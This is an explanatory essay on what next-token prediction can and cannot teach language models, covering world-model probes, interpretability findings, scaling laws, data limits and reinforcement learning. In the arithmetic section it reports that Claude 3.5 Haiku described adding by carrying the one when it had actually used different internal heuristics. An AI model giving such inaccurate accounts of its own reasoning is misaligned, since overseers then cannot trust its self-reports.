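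They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for probes on an untrained network. Next they edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edits reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

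This is strong evidence against the parrot claim for this network, because it predicted moves that fit an impossible board even though its training text contained no examples of play on such boards.

Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe, because simple ones that only took a weighted sum of the activations were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that simple probes work if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. A probe can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong property to look for.

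Later studies extended the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports similar findings for chess, where editing a network's record of the pieces shifted its predicted moves in the expected direction. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks that were each trained on more than one version of Othello. It reports that a probe for the classic game could also be used to edit boards in another version, and worked about as well as that version's own probe.

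A less encouraging result comes from *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), which searched for sequences of moves that would lead a game-playing network to predict an illegal move. When the network made such a prediction, the probe's reading of the board was often closer to the true position than the prediction was. The probe and the prediction also depended on almost entirely separate parts of the activations, and training the network to represent the board more clearly hardly reduced its mistakes. So the network contained a fairly good record of the board but made little use of it.

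In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) suggest that a network may learn only as much about an Othello board as it needs to predict the next move. They took a network that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained it further to output the whole board. The boards it produced contained mistakes but often had exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. Getting a disc's colour wrong does not make the next prediction worse if the colour doesn't affect which moves are legal.

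### Keeping track of a hidden process

In Othello, the moves so far determine the board completely, but readers of ordinary text can usually only guess at the facts behind it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues studied this kind of guessing in small transformers, the type of network most language models use. They trained the networks only to predict the next symbol in strings produced by simple random processes.

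Their introductory example is a process that repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where they are in the cycle. An ideal reader gives each possible hidden state *s* a probability, and after reading a symbol *x* updates these probabilities with Bayes's rule:

P(*s*′ | *x*) = Σ P(*s*) × P(*x*, *s*′ | *s*) / P(*x*),

where the sum runs over the states the process could have been in, and *s*′ is a state it could be in now. The full set of probabilities is called a belief state. If the reader starts with no idea and sees a 1, there is a two-thirds chance that the random digit comes next and a one-third chance that the fixed 0 does. If the reader then sees another 1, that must have been the random digit, so the next digit will be a 0.

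A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either 01 or 10. But the second digit after 01 is always 0, while the second digit after 10 is 1 three times out of four. A reader who remembered only the next-digit probabilities would lose this information.

Shai and colleagues predicted that trained networks would contain the ideal reader's belief states. For a process with three hidden states, each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for one such process the points form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training and vanished when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which string.

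In another process, every third digit depends on the two random digits before it, and many of the 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between these states in the activations closely matched the distances between the ideal reader's beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So training only to predict the next digit had led the network to keep distinctions that matter only for predicting later digits.

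Shai and colleagues didn't edit the activations, and they say they haven't shown that the networks carry out Bayes's rule. Their processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. An ideal reader of ordinary language would need far more belief states than a network has room for. A network would therefore have to compress them, and nobody knows what it would leave out.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

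Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a model that predicts well learns the laws behind its data. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights only to predict the next token in data from 10 million simulated solar systems. The tokens were the planets' coordinates at regular intervals. The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Newton's law can also be used to answer questions that Kepler's ellipses can't. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law by training it a little further to predict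 forces and looking at how it extrapolated. This method tests a network's behaviour without reading its activations.

After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then used a larger set of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. For one sample of systems, the best formula was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all equally meaningless. The same search found Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

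The way they turned positions into tokens may be part of the explanation. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network had 7,000 separate tokens for each coordinate. At the start of training, neighbouring tokens were no more alike than distant ones, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network needs an accurate measure of distance to calculate a force that depends on it.

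Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates with added random noise, and varied how many past positions the networks could see. With 100 positions, probes could read off the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes could read off the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well. The researchers call the first a Keplerian model of the world and the second a Newtonian one.

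These networks weren't next-token predictors in the strict sense, because they output coordinates and were trained to reduce squared error instead of log loss. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and didn't test whether the networks used the forces. Still, the comparison helps show what training for prediction favors. The Keplerian networks predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The ellipse is a real property of the orbit, so a network that finds it has learned more than surface patterns. But anyone who wanted a network to learn gravity had to keep it from using the method that predicted best.

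### Two-step recall and rhyme

Researchers have found more elaborate mechanisms in full-sized language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant that Anthropic had trained well beyond next-token prediction. They built a more readable copy of parts of the model out of 30 million "features", each of which tends to activate for one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested their conclusions by editing the original model.

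When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. It could have memorised this, or it could have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active before the model answered. When they suppressed these and activated features for California instead, the model answered Sacramento. The model was therefore using the state to find the capital, although they also found signs of a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

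"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even those explanations cover a small part of what the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does. In one example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it internally represents Texas before answering Austin. This shows that the model can combine two facts internally, but not how often it does so.

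Rhyming is a good test of whether a model plans, because a model that chose each word without looking ahead might get stuck at the end of a line with no suitable rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed *rabbit*, the model wrote a different line ending in *habit*. In 25 other poems, they activated features for *rabbit* or *green* at the line break, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

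In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, including base models. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one rhyme sound and first lines ending in another, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In one model, this changed the middle of the next line as well as its rhyme, from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

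In another test, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading up to that rhyme. Base models rhymed less reliably than versions with further training. This suggests that next-token prediction alone can produce some planning, and that later training improves the results.

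Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition of planning, in which a model has to represent a particular word or idea in advance, and that representation has to cause both the word and a suitable lead-up to it. They studied Qwen-3 models that had further training after the base stage. When a prompt described someone who handles financial records, the model with 14 billion weights usually wrote *an*, because it was about to write *accountant*. The smallest models always wrote *a*. Switching off the features for *accountant* made *an* less likely, and strengthening them helped the middle-sized models choose the right article.

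Hanna and Ameisen found that even the large Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets, although they often chose a rhyme early. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a similar result in three families of models. Larger models had more information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but whether they used it there depended on their size and design. Maar and colleagues call planning universal partly because they count any mid-line shift that makes the rhyme more likely as planning. On either definition, these plans extend over a few words, so they are little evidence that a model has goals.

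### Counting characters

Old emails, computer code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum length. To predict where a line will break, a model has to calculate that maximum, the number of characters in the current line and whether the next word will fit. People can see this at a glance, but a language model receives only tokens, which contain varying numbers of characters.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a maximum line length. In one example, the lines are up to 50 characters long, the current line has 42, and the next word is *aluminum*. The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight are left, so the model starts a new line.

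The model represents the number of characters so far in a line as a position along a twisting curve in six dimensions, and the line's full length as a position on a similar curve. Parts of the network rotate one curve against the other so that the two align near the end of the line. Later layers compare the space left with the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they erased the six dimensions, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. When they replaced the count with the count from a different point in a line, the model changed its prediction about whether the line would break.

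Alexander uses this example against the parrot claim, and it works well because predicting a line break is next-token prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku had other training too, but the skill probably didn't come from that, since Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models with only next-token training can do the task. They don't show that the tiny models use the same curves. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeated the test on openly available models, found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model does.

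### Arithmetic by partial rules

A network can also get right answers by combining many rough rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes how language models do sums as a "bag of heuristics". Single neurons respond to certain ranges or patterns of numbers and favour certain answers. One, for example, raises the scores of 5, 05 and 005. No single rule gives the answer, but the right answer can score highest because it satisfies the most rules. Vafa and colleagues cite similar findings for a network that plays Othello, so even a network with a usable record of the board may work out legal moves using many separate rules.

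Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the answer at around 92. Another used a memorised table of single-digit sums to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Alexander gives carrying the one as an example of the normal thinking that people and AIs share, but here the model had learned to describe that method and did not use it.

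The model calculates the answer rather than parroting it, though not by the method schools teach. The features that add 6 and 9 were also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in references to scientific papers. In one reference, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for 6 plus 9 with those for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998, which shows that it was calculating the year with the same features it used for plain sums.

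Rough rules are most likely to fail on unusual problems, because getting them right mattered little in training. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argue that we should expect a language model's strengths and weaknesses to reflect its training task, training text and design. In particular, models tend to be more accurate on tasks that are common in their training text. For example, the code rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, is popular on the internet. Moving each letter 12 places follows the same rule but is much rarer. A model that can do only the common version hasn't fully learned the rule.

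McCoy and colleagues still find it remarkable that a system trained to predict words can decode rot-13 at all. But success on a familiar task is limited evidence of what a model can do on an unfamiliar one. Hanna and Ameisen chose tasks that their models had probably seen in training, because models often do better on those. A model that plans ahead to write *an accountant* might not do so in a sentence unlike anything it has read.

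## Where next-word prediction runs out

People who expect a lot from next-word prediction sometimes say that it could make a network arbitrarily capable, because there is always harder text to predict. Taken literally, this means that a large enough network, trained for long enough, could learn any ability.

The claim could be false because some abilities don't lower the loss. For example, nothing a network could learn would help it predict a fair coin toss. The claim could also be false because training fails to find an ability that would lower the loss, such as reversing a hash. Engineers may be able to fix this second problem by changing the network, the text or the training procedure, but the first would remain however well they trained the network.

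### What ten times the data buys

Developers can forecast the loss of a large model by training many small ones and fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the results of more than 400 training runs with the formula

L = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is an estimate of the irreducible loss. *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss that comes from having too small a network, and *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss that comes from training on too little text. These two terms shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow, but *E* stays the same.

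The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart and found that the published curve fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the last term by about 13 per cent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. They later confirmed that their fitting program had also stopped too early.

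The table lists the original, unrounded constants next to the corrected ones and applies both sets to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The constants are for natural logarithms, and multiplying a loss by 1.44 converts it to bits.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 |
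| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 2.77 bits | 2.85 bits |
| Saving from ten times the weights | 0.067 bits | 0.065 bits |
| Saving from ten times the tokens | 0.099 bits | 0.062 bits |

With the corrected constants, 2.62 bits of Chinchilla's 2.85-bit loss are irreducible. The model's limited size accounts for 0.12 bits and its limited training text for 0.11. Training on ten times as much text would divide the 0.11 by 10<sup>0.3658</sup>, or about 2.3, which would lower the total loss by only 2 per cent. An infinitely large network trained on infinite text would lower the loss by only 0.23 bits.

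The average loss is a poor guide to ability, so a small remaining saving doesn't mean that progress is nearly over. In the earlier example with one sum per million tokens, learning to multiply saved about 0.000013 bits per token. A saving of 0.06 bits could therefore account for more than four thousand skills that each save as much. The formula doesn't show which skills a network gains as its loss falls, or whether reasoning is one of them.

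*E* is also just the level at which the fitted curve flattens out, not a direct measurement of the entropy of text. If none of the models in the study could factorise large numbers, they would all have had roughly the same loss on lists of factors, and the fit would have counted that loss as part of *E* even though a better predictor could remove it. The estimate is also rather sensitive to how the models' weights are counted. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately raised or lowered every model's number of weights by a constant, and *E* moved between 1.565 and 1.897. They still found that the study's main advice, to use about 20 training tokens per weight, was sound. But *E* can't show how intelligent a predictor could become.

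### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure allows for training on the same text more than once. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

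Models with published figures still train on far less text than the estimated stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens are 8 per cent of it, and the 12.5 trillion used for *Motif 3* (2026) are 4 per cent. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing used for pre-training grows fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by 3 per cent. If developers split the extra computing evenly between larger networks and more text, the amount of training text would double each year. A training set of Beam's size would then pass 300 trillion tokens in less than four years.

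According to the corrected scaling law, though, going from 23.8 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would save only about 0.02 bits per token. This figure is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of at most 500 billion tokens. If it is even approximately right, running out of ordinary web pages would matter less than running out of text on particular subjects. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, point out that the available text in mathematics, code and less common languages is often orders of magnitude less than developers have the computing power to train on. Even widely spoken languages can be scarce online. Chinese makes up just 1.3 per cent of web content, according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets for AI.

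Developers can train on the same text several times, up to a point. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that about four passes over the data did almost no harm compared with fresh text, that worthwhile gains continued to about 16 passes, and that they ended at 40, as *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises their results. Lovelace and colleagues found that further repetition can actually raise the loss on new text, because the network fits the details of its training text too closely. They add a penalty to the scaling law, which in its simplest form is

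*P* × *R* × *N*/*U*,

where *R* is the number of extra passes, *U* is the number of different tokens and *P* is a fitted constant. A network twice as large therefore pays twice the penalty for each extra pass. In one test with 500 million different tokens, the original scaling law recommended ten passes with 700 million weights, which gave a perplexity of 20.4. For the same computing, a fuller version of the new law recommended three passes with 2.2 billion weights, which gave 17.7.

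Better training methods also get more out of the same text. Kim and colleagues trained on only 200 million tokens and used much stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and makes overfitting less likely. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimate that standard training would need about five times as much text to match their best method, even with unlimited computing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and datasets of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better datasets reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

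Another option is synthetic text, which is written by models. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to compare different mixtures. When a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model, training on large datasets reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with web text alone. Rephrased text by itself was no faster than web text, and textbooks written by a model gave a notably higher loss. They also looked for "model collapse", a predicted decline in quality when models train on other models' output. They found no sign of it with rephrased text but some with mixtures that included the textbooks. They tested only one round, so the results don't show what would happen if each generation of models wrote the text for the next.

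*It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained only on text that other models had produced from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They came within 4.7 percentage points of a similar-sized model, Qwen3-0.6B, on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, after training on 80 to 700 times fewer tokens. They did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge. The experiment shows that a model can learn a lot from a small collection of facts if it sees them in many forms. But the models that wrote the training text had learned from plenty of human text, so the experiment doesn't show that human text is unnecessary.

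### A fixed number of steps per token

Another limit comes from how the network computes, and training on more text would not remove it. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it predicts the next token, whether the next word is *the* or the answer to a hard problem.

A text says that a ball is hidden under one of five cups, lists a series of shuffles that each rearrange all five cups, and asks where the ball is. Someone who follows the ball needs one step per shuffle. A network can take shortcuts by working on different parts of the list at once, but most experts believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place the problems that transformers can solve when they answer immediately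 inside TC<sup>0</sup>, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input.

Chain of thought removes this limit. The network writes down where the ball is after each shuffle, so it needs only the last position and the next shuffle to work out the new position. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if a transformer can write a polynomial number of intermediate steps, it can solve exactly the problems in the class P (as summarised in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, 2026). A polynomial number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any computer program, because it can use its own text as memory.

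A model can also add steps without writing them out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. The fixed limit on steps therefore comes from a common network design, which engineers can change without changing the loss.

Models still can't reverse hashes, even with chain of thought. A well-designed hash function with a 256-bit output has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible outputs, and no publicly known method of finding an input that gives a particular one is much better than trying inputs until one works. No network could write out that many attempts. Models trained on next-word prediction are therefore not "arbitrarily capable" if that includes reversing hashes, but this limit also applies to every other computer and every person.

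The theorems about chain of thought have the same gap as the argument from the orthogonality thesis. They show that some setting of the weights would solve a problem, but not that training would find it. Malach addresses learning in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023). Bachmann and Nagarajan explain in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that, by Malach's result, networks can learn some otherwise unlearnable tasks from next-token prediction if the training text includes the intermediate result of every step.

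Intermediate answers in the training text can help a network learn tasks such as deciding whether a string of a hundred 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. Changing any digit changes the answer, so a rule that uses only 99 of the digits does no better than guessing on random strings. If the text gives only the final answer, nothing in training indicates that such a rule is almost right. If the text gives a running answer after each digit, the network only has to learn how to combine the previous answer with the next digit, and each line contains a hundred examples.

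People often leave the intermediate steps out of what they write. Mathematicians publish the finished proof without the failed attempts, and most people who write "37 × 48 = 1776" don't show the working. Developers can have a model write the missing steps, and *It's All Training* did this by generating a line of reasoning for each known answer. Removing this reasoning from the training text lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 24.3 to 22.0 per cent and hardly changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so the added steps helped a little, at least in a small model. But the steps originally came from a much stronger model, so the result doesn't show how a model could learn steps that neither people nor other models have written down. Developers can also train a model on its own successful attempts, but then it is no longer learning to predict existing text.

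### Why the correct previous words can get in the way

During training, the network always receives the correct previous tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle, the path-star task, in which seeing those tokens stops the network from learning the solution.

The puzzle is like a metro map with five lines running out from a central station and four more stations on each line. Every station has a random number. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, the number of the central station, and the number of the station at the end of one line. It has to write the route from the central station to the end of that line.

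Say the correct route is 7, 31, 58, 12, 90. Five lines start at 7, and only one leads to 90. But the route is easy to find working back from 90, because 90 connects only to 12, 12 comes after 58, and 58 comes after 31. A network could trace the route backwards internally and then write it forwards.

During training, the network can predict most of the route by an easier method. When it has to predict 58, it has already been given the correct 31, so it can find the connection that leads on from 31 and copy the other number. It can predict 12 and 90 the same way. The network learns this method quickly, and the loss on these stations falls to almost zero, so predicting them no longer trains the network to trace the route backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do sums.

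Only the 31 is still hard to predict, because five connections lead on from 7. The network has to combine three backward steps to predict it, and a method that gets only two right does no better than chance. If each step had ten possible operations, three steps would have 1,000 combinations, and only the right one would lower the loss. Twenty backward steps would have 10<sup>20</sup> combinations.

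Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 route-finding puzzles until they predicted every training answer correctly. On new maps of the same shape, the networks found the route about as often as random guessing would, which is one time in five for a map with five lines. Networks previously trained on ordinary text also failed, as did networks of a different design called Mamba. When the researchers supplied a random first station, the networks nearly always continued along that station's line, wherever it led.

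The loss rewards the right solution. A network that guesses between five lines has a loss of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, on the first station, while a network that traces the route has a loss of zero. But gradient descent doesn't turn the first network into the second, and more training text of the same kind wouldn't help. This is a counterexample to the idea that a network will learn whatever would improve its predictions.

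When the researchers reversed the answers, so that the network had to write 90 first and 7 last, even small networks with no previous training learned the task. The reversed routes contained the same information, so the network's design hadn't been the obstacle.

The researchers also tried replacing the correct previous stations with dummy tokens, so that the network had to predict the whole route from the map alone, which is a form of multi-token prediction. In most cases this was so hard that the networks couldn't even learn the training examples. But on some easier maps they learned the task, and they became accurate on the later stations first, as one would expect if they were working backwards from the goal.

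It isn't clear how often ordinary text causes the same problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that novels might. A novel may begin with a conflict, then give the backstory that explains it and use that backstory to resolve it, so the writer has to settle the backstory before writing the opening. A network given both the conflict and the backstory can predict the resolution by simple inference, and may never learn that the writer had to plan the backstory first. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect such a network to write dull stories with arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings, but they haven't tested this.

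Language models do sometimes plan a rhyme in advance, but this may be easier to learn than the metro puzzle because a partial solution already helps. Even a rough representation of the coming rhyme slightly improves a network's predictions of several words in the line.

### Whether small errors add up

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has a more general argument against generating text one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens contains no errors is

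(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *e* = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being entirely right. The chance falls to 13 per cent for 200 tokens and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. On this argument, long reasoning is almost certain to go wrong, even if the model is very good at each step.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster, because some questions are much harder for a model than others. Suppose a model averages one error per hundred tokens, but all its errors occur in one answer out of ten. Then 90 per cent of its 100-token answers contain no errors, even though its average error rate is the same as before.

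The formula also assumes that there is a single correct answer and that any departure from it ruins the whole response. Most questions have many good answers, and an unusual word in a summary needn't make the next sentence false. A model can also write "that can't be right" and correct its mistake. If it caught and repaired 95 per cent of its mistakes, the rate of uncorrected errors would fall from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent per token, and the chance of a sound 100-token answer would rise from 37 to 95 per cent. For a 1,000-token answer, the chance would be 61 per cent. Correction at a fixed rate therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it, so very long tasks need repeated checks or some outside test.

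Base training is a poor way to teach a network to correct its own mistakes. During training, the network never has to continue from them, so it can learn about correction only from text in which people notice and fix their own. This weakness comes from how developers train base models and not from the loss itself, since predicting a correction would lower the loss wherever the text contained one.

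Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that LeCun's argument assumes the network is right 99 per cent of the time at each step, in which case a separate program could check the steps and back up after an error. In the metro puzzle, however, the network does no better than chance at choosing the first station, before any errors can accumulate. A program could still find the route by trying all five lines and checking which one reached the goal, but then the program would be solving the puzzle by search.

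### A cure that nobody has written about

Another objection is that predicting text does not require searching for new answers. If a text begins "The cure for motor neurone disease is", a good continuation is "not yet known", because that is what people write. A model can therefore predict what people write about a cure without having found one.

A user could try to get around this by asking the model to continue a lecture from 2040 by the scientist who found the cure. Predicting the real lecture perfectly would require knowing the cure. But the lecture isn't in the training text, so training never corrects the network for describing a plausible cure that doesn't work. This limit comes from how developers calculate the loss, which covers only text that already exists.

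Existing text includes many past discoveries, and a network could in principle lower its loss by working them out, but memorizing later explanations of them is usually easier. Training text that includes Alexander Fleming's first report on penicillin also includes thousands of later pages that explain what penicillin does. A network that has memorized those explanations can predict the report well without learning how to make a discovery.

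Search means proposing many candidates, testing them and keeping the ones that work. A predictor can be very useful for proposing candidates. If each suggestion independently has a one in a thousand chance of being right, 3,000 different suggestions have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one right answer. The model may be unable to identify it, so the search depends on the test. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, but testing a drug takes years of trials.

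The model could also predict the results of the tests, since language models have beaten neuroscientists at picking out the real results of experiments. But when real cures are rare, most of the candidates that pass an unreliable test can be useless. If only one of 1,000 candidates is a real cure, a test that passes every real cure and 5 per cent of the useless candidates will pass about 51, of which 50 are useless.

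Next-word prediction doesn't prevent a network from searching in its chain of thought. To factorise 8,633, it could try each prime number in turn and reach 89 on the twenty-fourth attempt. A training text that contains only "8633, 89, 97" has no space for these attempts between the number and its factors, but a text that recorded each attempt could teach the method. The network could then use it on numbers that nobody had factorised, as long as they were small enough.

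Some cures may already be implicit in what people have written, with one clue in a paper on genetics and another in a paper on an old drug. A network that can combine facts from different writers might find such a cure without new experiments. In other cases, nobody has collected the necessary evidence. If two drugs look equally promising in everything published, a predictor can't learn from that text which one works, so somebody has to run a trial.

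## What reinforcement learning adds to prediction

The strongest models of 2026 have learned from their own attempts at problems as well as from existing text, so their abilities don't show what prediction alone can do. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described that work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a computer-checked version of the proof.

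These proofs show that a network that writes one token at a time can find new mathematics, but we can't credit them to prediction alone. To judge what prediction contributed, we need to know what training on attempts does and how much the base model could already do.

### Learning from attempts

For years, developers mostly improved models by training larger predictors on more text. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a later shift towards giving existing base models large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5.

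The usual method for mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training program gives the model a problem and has it write several attempts, each with a chain of thought. It then checks each attempt by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on the code, so nobody has to write out the correct working. Attempts that pass get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

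McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, sets this procedure beside base training to show how similar they look. In base training, the program moves the weights in the direction

∇ log *q*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub><t</sub>),

where *x*<sub>t</sub> is the token that came next in an existing text, *x*<sub><t</sub> is everything before it, and ∇ stands for the direction that raises the quantity fastest. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the direction is

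(*r* − *b*) × Σ ∇ log *q*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *y*<sub><t</sub>),

where the *y*'s are tokens that the model wrote itself, *r* is the reward for the attempt, and *b* is the average reward for all the attempts at that problem.

Suppose a model attempts 37 × 48 eight times and gets the correct answer, 1776, twice. The average reward is 0.25, so *r* − *b* is 0.75 for the two successes and −0.25 for the six failures. The program makes every token in the successful attempts more likely, including any unnecessary steps, and every token in the failed attempts less likely, including any correct steps. Over many problems, good steps become more likely because they appear more often in successful attempts.

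Reinforcement learning makes a token more likely if it was part of a successful attempt, whether or not a person would have written it. The chess networks that learned from weak players' games had to give blunders a realistic probability to keep their loss low, but reinforcement learning would penalise those blunders. McGoldrick says it would be strange to call a chess engine a "next-move predictor" if it had learned which moves win by exploring games of its own. An assistant still produces one token at a time, but after this training its probabilities are no longer simply estimates of what comes next in existing text.

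The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If all eight attempts fail, *r* − *b* is zero for each of them and the weights don't change. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10<sup>47</sup> attempts, so it would never get a reward. Base training makes success common enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

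### How much the base model could already do

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics, they started from base models with 7 billion to 32 billion weights. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

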